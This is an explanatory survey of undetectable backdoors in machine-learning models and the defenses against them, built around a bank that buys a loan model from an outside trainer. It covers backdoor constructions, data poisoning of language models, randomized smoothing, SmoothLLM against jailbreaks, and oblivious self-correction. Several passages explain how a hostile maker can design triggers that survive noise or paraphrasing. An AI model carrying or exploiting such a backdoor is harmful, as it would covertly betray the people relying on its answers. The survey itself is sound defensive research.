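# Defending against AI backdoors that cannot be detected: neutralization, anomaly flags, and their use between rival states

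## Backdoors, and why some cannot be detected

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a deliberately hidden behavior that appears only on inputs carrying a secret feature. The feature, or an input that carries it, is called the trigger. Whoever planted the backdoor can produce triggers at will, while to everyone else the model appears to work normally. Backdoors are a risk wherever one party trains a model and another relies on it, which is now common because training takes computing power and expertise that most users lack.

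*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a model that approves or refuses loans based on an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. Before using the model, the bank tests it on past applications that Snoogle never saw, and the model does well. Snoogle then sells applicants instructions for changing the last few digits of the amount they request, and the model approves anyone who follows them.

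Two numbers describe such an attack. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If 1,000 applicants who deserve a refusal buy the service and the model approves 950 of them, the rate is 95%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which have no trigger. An attacker wants both to be high. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its definition, which requires the model to give the attacker's chosen answer on nearly every triggered input while its error on ordinary inputs rises by no more than a small constant. The bank's test measured only clean accuracy. Triggers almost never appear by chance in real applications, so a longer test of the same kind would not have helped.

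The bank's other options depend on its access to the model. With black-box access, it can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, it has the full description of the model, including its weights, which are the numbers set during training. Both terms here describe the defender's access, though elsewhere in the security literature they often describe the attacker's.

### Three separate questions

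A suspicious bank might try to find out whether the model contains a backdoor. It might try to find out whether the application it is processing is a trigger, which is run-time detection. Or it might look for a way to use the model safely without answering either question, which is neutralization.

People often confuse detecting a backdoored model with flagging a triggered input or neutralizing a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues add a little to the confusion by writing that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions. Their theorems concern whether anyone can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, and the proofs assume that the tester has the model but no trigger. A bank judging a live application has more information, because during an attack it also has a triggered input. The theorems don't rule out neutralization either, because a bank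 can apply the same precaution to every model's answers without learning which models needed it. Goldwasser and colleagues drew the same conclusion, called for defenses that work without detection, and offered one that averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input.

### What the 2022 theorems establish

The definition starts from an honest training procedure, Train, which produces a classifier h. A backdoor is a pair of algorithms. One of them, Backdoor, produces a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. The other, Activate, takes any input x and the key and returns a nearby input x′ on which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test D can separate the two classifiers, that is, if

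|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible for every D whose running time is polynomial in the size of the model. In the black-box version D may only query the classifier. In the white-box version D receives all of it.

The definition compares the suspect model with the output of one particular honest procedure, so every theorem of this kind holds relative to that baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a good deal below. The definition also considers only testers limited to efficient computation, so a tester with unlimited time might still detect the backdoor.

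Any training procedure can be given a backdoor that is undetectable to someone with only black-box access to the model, provided that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. The construction relies on digital signatures, which are tags that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoor is also non-replicable, so someone who watches many triggered applications go through still cannot make a new one. Without the key, even someone who reads the model's code cannot find an input on which it departs from the original. But that reader may well notice the signature-checking machinery, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, so the theorem guarantees undetectability only against defenders who cannot look inside the model.

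The white-box theorems are stronger but much narrower, covering two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. In a random Fourier feature network, the hidden layer multiplies the input by random numbers and applies a cosine, and training changes only the final layer. The other kind replaces the cosine with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In both, the dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. So even a proof that Snoogle ran the right program on the right data would not assure the bank that the network has no backdoor, unless the proof also covered the source of randomness.

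The change to the input can be very small. For an input of d numbers, the Fourier backdoor needs a perturbation of size about d^ε, where the attacker can choose ε close to zero. Ordinary adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that fool honestly trained classifiers, typically need about √d. Undetectable backdoors are also a problem for certifying that a classifier has no adversarial examples. Suppose a training method guarantees that there are none. If the method has an undetectable backdoor, then there is a second classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can tell the two classifiers apart.

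The white-box theorems, as they stood in 2022, give a bank limited cause for worry. They rely on a first layer that stays random, whereas training adjusts all the layers of networks in use, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept. The Fourier backdoor is also easy to copy, because activating it means adding the same secret vector to any input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples for that network than the backdoor's own, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power. However, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it with ordinary numerical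 software, and they found no difference from clean models in statistical tests.

### Extensions to deeper networks in 2026

Choudhary and colleagues extended the white-box guarantee to models that people download. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, alters the weights of the last, fully connected layers of a trained image classifier. They tested it on three architectures and three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the attack success rate was 99.5% for a simple convolutional network, 93.5% for the larger ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a small Vision Transformer. Accuracy stayed within 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of the clean model's. Three published detectors, which try to reconstruct a trigger, achieved a mean advantage of 0.12 (0 is guessing) across all nine combinations of architecture and image set.

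The failure of three detectors is weak evidence that a fourth would fail. The theorem is meant to cover all detectors, but it requires a clean model to compare with the backdoored one. Nobody knows what distribution the weights of an honestly trained deep network follow, so there is no natural choice. Choudhary and colleagues use the original classifier with a little random noise added to its weights. If the original classifier decides by a large enough margin, the noise leaves its answers unchanged, and telling the backdoored model from this noisy clean one is at least as hard as a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

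A defender could refuse both. A bank that holds a trusted original can reject any copy whose weights differ, without learning whether the difference is harmless noise or a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues would call that detector unsound because it rejects clean models, though a cautious bank might accept that. This doesn't work when the maker of the original is the suspect, because the bank then has no trusted model to compare with.

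Bogdanov and colleagues removed the limit on the tester's computing power. Their result covers deep networks that meet three conditions: the first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, the later layers stretch or shrink distances only by a bounded factor, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. For these networks, the honest and backdoored models come from distributions so close that no test, however long it runs, gains an advantage of more than about √(m/n), leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. With hundredfold compression, that limit is roughly a tenth, so a faint statistical trace may remain.

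Their backdoor lets the owner of the secret make a large change to the input while barely moving the output, whereas Snoogle's trick flipped the answer with a tiny change. In the bank example, an attacker could alter an approved application to describe a quite different applicant, and the model would treat the two as nearly the same. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, the model placed an altered ankle boot much closer to the original than to another ankle boot. The owner's advantage over everyone else in producing such pairs grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m.

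Both teams also describe earlier work by Kalavasis and colleagues, which uses indistinguishability obfuscation to cover a broader class of networks, including language models. This method scrambles programs so that two programs of the same size that compute the same function cannot be told apart. It remains far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the "honest" models used as the baseline in the Kalavasis theorem must also contain scrambled circuits, which no ordinary developer would put there. None of these white-box results covers a large language model trained in the usual way.

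### Backdoors installed through poisoned data

A result from October 2026 suggests otherwise. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who works only by poisoning, which means adding training examples whose labels teach the model to misbehave on triggers. Kaneko uses "verifier" for the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, and asks whether such an attacker could install a verifier that no defender could work out, just as nobody can work out a signing key from signatures.

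Kaneko proved that an attacker who only poisons the training data cannot plant an undetectable backdoor. Suppose that Snoogle plants its backdoor with 500 labeled loan applications, some triggered and some ordinary. From these examples, the model learns the verifier, the rule that separates triggered applications from ordinary ones, well enough to respond to new triggers. A bank with 500 such labeled examples can run the same training, and its copy will recognize triggers about as reliably as Snoogle's model does. If the verifier is too hard to learn, the bank's training fails, but so does Snoogle's, and the backdoor is never planted. A secret key does not change this. Either the key is in the input, where the bank can read it, or it reaches the weights through the labels and the same argument applies.

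Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters followed the pattern. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. Both stayed at chance when Kaneko chose the secret so that finding it meant solving a hard cryptographic problem. The two also moved together for backdoors from the literature that rely on sentence structure, writing style or word statistics.

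The theorem assumes the defender starts with a lot. The bank needs labeled examples of triggered inputs, which white-box access does not supply. In practice, these come from red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) or from investigating an attack that has already happened. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing the verifier is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. The theorem does not help a bank without known triggers detect a backdoor.

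Kaneko's theorem does not cover a maker who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. The proof depends on the secret reaching the model only through the labels, so that a defender with equivalent labels has everything the training run had. If Snoogle writes the secret into the weights directly, or hides it in the random numbers, the bank can rerun the training on as many labeled examples as it likes and still lack the secret. Kaneko places the 2022 constructions in this category. The two results are compatible because the theorem applies to an outsider who slips bad data into someone else's training set, not to a company or government that trains the model itself. Most research on language-model backdoors also studies the kind of poisoning Kaneko analyzes, so a detector's success there is weak evidence that it would work against a hostile maker.

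### Whether the hardness assumptions still stand

Nearly every theorem above assumes that some computational problem is hard, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems overturned several beliefs about which problems are hard.

| Construction | What its undetectability depends on |
|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures (black-box) | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | Lattice problems are hard, through a continuous form of learning with errors |
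| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU network | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | No assumption |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Secure obfuscation exists |

The best-known of the refuted assumptions is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three terms. Under the hypothesis, any algorithm for n variables needs at least 2^(εn) time for some fixed ε above zero. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic that need only 2^O(n log log n / √log n), which refutes it. The saving is slight. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2^256, a number of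 78 digits. Brunner and colleagues argue that an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, remains plausible. It rules out any algorithm that runs in time 2^(n^(1−ε)).

None of the backdoor theorems assumes ETH. They require that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution, and the new algorithms are far from polynomial. The refutation could still undermine these assumptions indirectly, by speeding up any problem that translates compactly into 3SAT. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists some that do, such as finding a large set of unconnected points in a network, and others whose natural translation uses too many variables to give a speedup. The method also applies to cryptography. In *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, kjfriedo reports that researchers in Bochum found a faster attack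 on elliptic curves, which underlie many signature schemes in use. The black-box backdoor does not depend on elliptic curves, because it works with any signature scheme, and one-way functions are enough to build one.

**Sparse PCA and planted clique.** Sparse PCA is the problem of deciding whether a collection of random vectors is pure noise or varies slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. The main reason to think it is hard is its link to another problem, planted clique. Suppose someone flips a coin for each pair of n points to decide whether to join them, and then may or may not pick k of the points and join all of them to one another. The problem is to tell whether the second step took place. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026) reports that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time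 method for k well below √n, and that several broad families of algorithms provably fail.

The ETH refutation does not affect the planted clique conjecture. Exhaustive search already solves planted clique in time n^O(log n), because a purely random network contains only tiny cliques and a slightly larger one reveals the plant. That is far faster than anything the new 3SAT algorithms could offer. The conjecture is only that no algorithm can do much better. The version in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) rules out algorithms of size n^O((log n)^α) for some α below 1. That paper appeared in November and builds public-key encryption on the conjecture, so at least some cryptographers still trust it. However, the evidence for the conjecture concerns known families of methods, and 2026 produced several algorithms that experts had not expected.

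**Learning with errors** (LWE) is the problem of telling a system of linear equations, each with a small random error, from random numbers. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough to solve it. Its difficulty rests on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers distinguish structured lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry that makes encryption faster, from unstructured ones. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an AI model, that solves certain structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, about n^O(log n). Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that the structured variants Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

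The backdoor theorems rely on unstructured problems. Goldwasser and colleagues use arbitrary lattices, and Bogdanov and colleagues use plain learning with errors. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured systems and no better classical attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. Even for structured lattices the danger is remote so far, because the speedup appears only at sizes vastly larger than those in the encryption standards (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026).

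Two other attacks are less serious than they sound. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (ChatGPT and Smart, 2026) derives one from the ETH refutation, but it is mainly aimed at structured problems and would become useful only at astronomical sizes. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) attacks the unstructured problem in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n), but only where the errors are unusually small or the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, is unusually large. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, November 2026) still assumes that no 2^o(n) attack exists for more typical errors and moduli, which is a far stronger assumption than the backdoor theorems require.

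Bogdanov and colleagues write that obfuscation is believed to exist under well-founded assumptions, but their paper dates from July, before the autumn's results.

What is known about attacks on lattice cryptography could change at short notice. The anoni.net community reports, in *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), that in early December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI then said that the discoveries behind this advice were weaknesses unrelated to the published lattice papers. As of December 5, there was no public record of a practical break of any encryption in use. If one of those weaknesses extended to unstructured lattices, the Fourier-feature backdoor would lose its proof of undetectability, but the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would remain as hard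 to detect as before. Their proof relies on the hardness of learning with errors only to show that outsiders cannot produce the same colliding inputs. Honest models also have such inputs, so a bank that found one could not tell from it whether its model had a backdoor.

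## Averaging the model's answers over noisy inputs

A trigger works only if it reaches the model intact, and the bank controls what reaches the model. The bank can therefore alter every loan application slightly before scoring it. If Snoogle's trigger is in the last digits of the requested amount, adding or subtracting a random few hundred dollars will usually scramble it.

Randomized smoothing turns this idea into a procedure. The user picks a noise level σ and, for an input x made of d numbers, does the following:

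1. Draw k noise vectors, in which every entry is an independent Gaussian (bell-curve) random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Add each vector to x and query the model on the k noisy copies.
3. Average the outputs if they are numbers, or count votes if they are classes.
4. Return the average or the winning class, and decline to answer if the vote is too close.

Black-box access is enough for all four steps. The method comes from research on adversarial examples, where Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed it as PixelDP. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave it its present name and the best possible guarantee. Suppose there are two classes and the model picks one of them on a share p > 1/2 of all noisy copies. The smoothed classifier then gives that class everywhere within distance σΦ⁻¹(p) of x, where Φ⁻¹ converts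 a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

A bank under attack receives the triggered application and never sees the original. The guarantee still helps because it covers changes in every direction, including back to the original. If the trigger moved the application by less than the radius, the smoothed classifier would have given the original the same answer, so the applicant gained nothing by paying Snoogle.

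### A guarantee that needs no trust in the model

Goldwasser and colleagues adapted smoothing to models from a hostile maker. Their Theorem 7.1 concerns models whose output is a number between −1 and 1, such as a credit score. Write h for the delivered model and g for the smoothed one, so that g(x) is the average of h(x + t) over the random noise t. The first part of the theorem is

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖,

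where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between two inputs and e√2 is about 3.84.

This holds for every h, including one that Snoogle designed to defeat it. The noisy copies of x form a cloud, as do those of y, and the two clouds almost coincide when x and y are close compared with σ. Both g(x) and g(y) average the same function h, so they can differ only because one cloud is denser than the other in some places. Snoogle can choose h's values there, but only between −1 and 1 (the bank can clip anything outside that range), and it can't influence the clouds because the bank draws the noise.

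The proof in the 2022 paper drops a cross term when it compares the two clouds of noisy inputs. The conclusion still holds, because a result that Cohen and colleagues cite implies the same kind of bound with a smaller constant, about 0.80 instead of 3.84.

The second part of the theorem concerns accuracy and does need assumptions. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L times r. If the ground truth (the correct answer for each input) is L-Lipschitz and the inputs are spread uniformly over some region, then the average error of g exceeds that of h by at most 2Lσ√d. The √d appears because a noise vector with d entries has a typical length of σ√d, so the model is evaluated at points about that far from x, where the correct answer may be different.

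These assumptions are about the world rather than about Snoogle, and the bank doesn't have to rely on them, because it can measure the smoothed model's error on past applications. If the error is too high, the bank has lost some accuracy, but the first part of the theorem still holds.

The bank cannot compute g exactly, so it estimates the average from k queries. The estimate falls within 0.01 of the true value with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−0.00005k), so about 106,000 queries are enough for 99% confidence. With a tolerance of 0.1, about 1,060 queries are enough. Neither number depends on the size of the input.

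### The guarantee in numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the theorem with L = d^(−3/4) and σ = εd^(1/4), where the delivered model's own error is at most ε. Averaging then adds at most 2ε, so the total error is at most 3ε. Two inputs closer than εd^(1/4)/(4√2e) receive outputs that differ by at most 1/4. They conclude that an attacker has to flip on the order of √d entries of a binary input to change the output drastically.

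If each entry is 0 or 1, flipping one entry moves the input by a distance of 1. For ε = 0.05, the protected radius is 0.05 · d^(1/4)/15.38.

| Entries in the input (d) | Noise per entry (σ) | Protected radius | Flipped entries covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 million | 1.6 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 100 million | 5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 8.95 billion | 15.4 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 143 billion | 30.8 | 2.0 | 4 |

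The number of covered flips is √d divided by about 95,000, so an input needs about nine billion entries before one flip is covered. The sharper constant of 0.80 lowers that threshold to about 17 million entries, still roughly 110 times as many as a 224 × 224 color image contains.

The example also has a deeper problem: the model has almost nothing to predict. Two 0/1 inputs are never more than √d apart, so a ground truth with L = d^(−3/4) varies by at most d^(−1/4) over all possible inputs. At nine billion entries that is 0.003, on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that gave everyone the same suitable score would be much more accurate than one with an error of 0.05. Changing ε doesn't help, because covering one flip requires d^(1/4) to be at least 15.4/ε, and the correct answers then vary by at most ε/15.4.

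Goldwasser and colleagues say their ground truth does not change drastically unless about d^(3/4) entries flip. This measures distance by the number of flipped entries, whereas their theorem uses straight-line distance. They say a similar theorem holds for random bit flips and the number of flipped entries, but they do not work out its constants. The √d result therefore shows how protection scales with input size, but not whether a model of realistic size has any protection.

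Smoothing is more promising when each entry can take a wide range of values. If every entry ranges over a width w, the added error is at most a fraction 2σ/w of the largest variation in the correct answers that L allows, which is small when σ is small compared with w. Loan amounts are like this, because they range over tens of thousands of dollars and Snoogle's customers change only the last few digits.

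### What the noise costs

The best-known measurements come from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Cohen and colleagues smoothed a standard image classifier, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. The share of photographs that the smoothed classifier both labeled correctly and could certify was lower:

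| Certified radius | Best σ | Correct and certified | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each. A trigger that changes 100 pixels from black to white has size 10, more than three times the largest radius in the table.

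These figures are for classifiers trained on noisy photographs. Classifiers are ordinarily trained without added noise, so they may do badly on noisy photographs, and smoothing then averages bad answers. The bank would therefore want Snoogle to train the model with noise. Snoogle could instead deliver a model that fails under even slight noise, but the bank would discover this when it measured the smoothed model's accuracy, and could refuse it.

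Smoothing also multiplies the amount of computation. With 100 noisy copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier gave no answer on 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer on 1%. Certifying a radius took 100,000 copies and 110 seconds per photograph. An attacker can also prevent the classifier from answering by designing inputs on which the vote is nearly tied.

### Triggers that survive the noise

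Smoothing protects only up to a distance set by σ, so a maker can defeat it with a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues explain how to modify their signature backdoor to do this. Snoogle would encode the signature with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy for the model to recover a damaged signature. The backdoor then fires despite the noise, as long as the noise is much smaller than the trigger.

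The bank can choose σ after Snoogle has delivered the model, but it can't raise σ beyond the point where accuracy becomes unacceptable. Snoogle can measure that limit and build a trigger that exceeds it. Snoogle could also change the shape of the trigger, for instance by changing a few entries a lot instead of many entries a little. Its main constraint is that people may notice large changes. An applicant can freely adjust the last digits of a loan amount, but doubling a stated income invites questions. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on other checks to catch changes of that size.

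Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud-screening model from a company called Eve, which keeps a secret list of people it favors. If Eve knows roughly what a favored person's filing will look like, it can build the model to label every filing in that neighborhood as honest. The noisy copies of the filing then all get the same wrong label, and the smoothed model repeats it with full confidence. Theorem 7.1 still holds, because nearby filings do receive similar answers. Overall accuracy barely changes, because so few real filings fall in the neighborhood.

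Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues conclude that smoothing is not an effective defense against malicious backdoors, and their own method queries the model on inputs far from x. Their objection is decisive when the attacker knows the target in advance, but it is weaker against Snoogle, whose business depends on serving any applicant who pays. Snoogle cannot corrupt the model's answers near every possible applicant, because the bank's accuracy test would reveal the errors. It could corrupt one remote region and sell instructions for moving an application there, but the change to the application would then be a large trigger.

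Smoothing has no effect on the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. In their backdoored model, the first layer compresses its input and maps two very different inputs to almost the same point. Adding the same noise to both inputs shifts the layer's two outputs equally, so the smoothed answers stay as close together as before.

### Noise for text

Gaussian noise cannot be added directly to words, so the closest counterpart for language models is random deletion. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) drops each token (a word or part of a word) with some probability, classifies many of the shortened copies and takes a vote. It measures the distance between two texts by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Two texts a few edits apart share most of their words, so random deletion often reduces both to the same shorter text. This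 overlap plays the same role as the overlapping clouds of Gaussian noise, and it is why a method that only deletes words can also protect against inserted and substituted ones.

The deletion rate must be above 50% to outvote even a one-word trigger. Suppose a backdoor fires whenever its trigger word is present. If the defender deletes 10% of the words, 90% of the copies still contain the trigger, and the majority vote gives the attacker's answer. If any one of r planted words can fire the backdoor, a copy is safe only if all r are deleted. At a 90% deletion rate, most copies are safe only if r is 6 or less.

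Longer texts tolerate more deletion, so AdaptDel raises the deletion rate with the length of the text. A classifier may still recognize the topic of a long news article from a tenth of its words, but a one-line question to a chatbot would become unintelligible if the same share were deleted.

A simple vote does not work for models that write free text, because two long answers are almost never identical. SmoothLLM, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), alters a percentage of the characters in many copies of a prompt, combines the responses and returns a single one. At nearly all noise levels, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, by at least half. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack string rarely works after a certain number of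 character changes and that the attacker does not adapt to the altered copies. A backdoor's maker can break the first assumption by training the model to respond to misspelled triggers as well. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) instead adds noise to the numerical vectors that represent the words and takes a majority vote over the output tokens. This resembles the Gaussian method, but the user needs access to the model's internals.

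The user can also have a second model paraphrase each prompt. As *Probe before You Talk* (2025) points out, this works only if rewording removes the trigger, which is true only of some triggers. The user also has to trust the paraphrasing model.

Results on backdoored language models vary widely. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) tested paraphrasing by GPT-3.5-turbo on a model merged from several others, one of them backdoored. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrasing on LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words in parallel instead of writing from left to right. The trigger was an emoji.

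*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed specifically for backdoors. It searches for the parts of a text where small edits change the model's answer most, since a trigger is likely to be there, and concentrates its random edits on those parts. Then 20 copies of the model, each with a little noise in its weights, vote on the answer. The user therefore needs white-box access and must also fine-tune the model.

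| Defense | Attack success | Performance on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, merged model (*Merge Hijacking*) | From 100% to 39.4% on the test set with the largest drop | Accuracy falls by at most 3% |
| Paraphrase, LLaDA-8B (Cao and colleagues) | From 100% to 94.9% | Share of answers judged correct falls from 82.8% to 66.4% |
| Targeted edits and noisy weights, BERT-base (He and colleagues) | 37–45% remains | 80–86% accuracy |
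| Targeted edits and noisy weights, LLaMA3-8B (He and colleagues) | 24–27% remains | 89–92% accuracy |

Cao and colleagues also tried deleting tokens at random, using one altered prompt and no vote. Below a 10% deletion rate, the attack usually still succeeded more than 90% of the time. At 10% and above, the backdoored model answered fewer than 60% of ordinary questions acceptably, and a clean model fewer than 70%. The defense did not work at any rate that kept the model useful.

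The method of He and colleagues allowed the fewest successful attacks, but those that remained suggest that its certificate is not reliable in practice. On a sentiment analysis test, the average certified radius was 35% of the words in a text, yet the strongest attack on BERT-base still succeeded 45% of the time. The proof assumes that the smoothed model agrees with a clean model on every ordinary input. He and colleagues say that their weight noise approximately ensures this, but a user without a clean model cannot check it.

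A maker who expects any of these defenses can choose a trigger that is part of the text's meaning, such as a date, a topic or the name of a ministry. A faithful paraphrase has to keep the trigger, because removing it would change the question. In images, some level of noise will often hide a small trigger and leave the object recognizable, but there may be no level that hides this kind of trigger and preserves the question.

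### Certified training is a different defense

Several methods with similar names apply the noise during training. Rose and Oprea (2026) show in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* that three of them are special cases of one scheme, in which the defender makes many randomized versions of the training data, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. RAB adds Gaussian noise to the training examples, bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data, and BagFlip combines random samples with random changes to features and labels.

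The reasoning is the same as for smoothed inputs, but applied to the entire training set instead of a single input. A few poisoned examples barely change the distribution of randomized training sets, so they barely change the vote. Rose and Oprea's certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same within limits on four quantities: how many training examples the attacker altered, how far the attacker moved each one, how much the labels changed, and how much the attacker changed the input at run time. Rose and Oprea bound the effect of each component separately and combine the results, whereas earlier proofs needed a new derivation for each kind of noise.

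All of this requires the defender to train the model. Like Kaneko's theorem, the certificate covers a bank that trains its own model on data from outsiders, but not one that uses a finished model from Snoogle.

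## Recovering an answer from the model's answers to other inputs

Smoothing queries the model only near the input x, so a maker who knows x in advance can corrupt all the answers there. Self-correction instead computes the answer for x from the model's answers to other inputs, which the user draws at random so that each one, taken alone, looks like a typical input. Snoogle can corrupt the answers to a small share of inputs without failing the bank's accuracy test, but it cannot predict which inputs the bank will draw, and most draws will miss the corrupted ones.

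Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues turned this idea into a defense against backdoors. They call it oblivious because it never looks for a backdoor, and they compare it to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody has detected. The defense needs only black-box access to the model. Kaneko, whose method depends on known triggers, describes oblivious defense as the natural response for a defender who cannot obtain any triggers.

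### Correcting a faulty adding program

Computer scientists developed self-correction in the 1980s to get reliable answers from programs with bugs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, which means that results wrap around at n, as hours do at 12. P gives a wrong answer on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user draws a random number u and calls P three times:

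1. Ask P for a = x + u.
2. Ask P for b = y − u.
3. Ask P for a + b, which equals x + y because u cancels out.

With n = 100, x = 70, y = 50 and u = 45, the three answers are 15, 5 and 20, and 20 is 120 modulo 100.

All three calls are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. That is worse than P's average of 85%, but it holds for every x and y, including the pairs on which P is always wrong. The user can therefore repeat the procedure with a new u each time and take the most common result. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of many independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. With 501 votes, the chance that the right answer fails to win a majority is therefore at most exp(−2 × 501 × 0.114²), or about two in a million. This takes 1,503 calls for one sum. Asking P directly 501 times would not help, because P would repeat the same mistake.

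This version works only because the errors fall at random. The first call always contains x, so a hostile maker could make P wrong on every sum that starts with x. Those sums make up only one in n of all inputs, too few for an accuracy test to detect, but every vote would begin with a wrong number. Against a hostile maker, each query has to be drawn at random from all possible inputs, whatever x and y are. For addition, the user could shift x and y by two independent random amounts and subtract both shifts from the result.

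*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) describes a classic method that meets this condition. The paper is a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, a co-author of the oblivious defense paper. The ground truth f is a polynomial of degree d in n variables, with arithmetic modulo a large prime. To find f(x), the user draws a random direction b and queries the model at x + b, x + 2b and so on up to x + (d + 1)b. Each of these points, taken alone, is equally likely to be any possible input. Along the line, f is a polynomial in one variable, and d + 1 values determine it, so the user can calculate its value at x without querying x. If the model is wrong on at most one input in 3(d + 1), all the answers are right at least two-thirds of the time, and taking a majority vote over many random lines makes an error very unlikely.

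### What the defense promises

No method can guarantee the correct decision on every loan, because even a clean model makes mistakes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead define security by canonicalization, which requires the output to be essentially the same as that of a clean model chosen independently of the suspect one.

In the formal definition, D is the distribution of real cases with their correct labels. For each D there must be a distribution of clean models that depends only on D. The defense is secure if, for every suspect model whose error on D is at most ε₀, it produces a model that has error at most ε₁ and is almost indistinguishable from a draw from that clean distribution. The bank therefore gets almost the same distribution of models whichever sufficiently accurate model Snoogle chooses. The clean model could be the one the bank would have got by training honestly on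 its own data. It may still misjudge an applicant, but Snoogle had no influence over which one.

"Essentially the same" has a strong and a weak version. The strong version, total variation security, means that no event is noticeably more likely with the repaired model than with the clean one. The weak version, cutoff security, means that the repaired answer to each input lies within δ of the clean answer, except with negligible probability. Under the weak version, if the bank approves scores above 0.5 and an applicant's clean score is within δ of 0.5, Snoogle may still be able to decide whether the applicant is approved.

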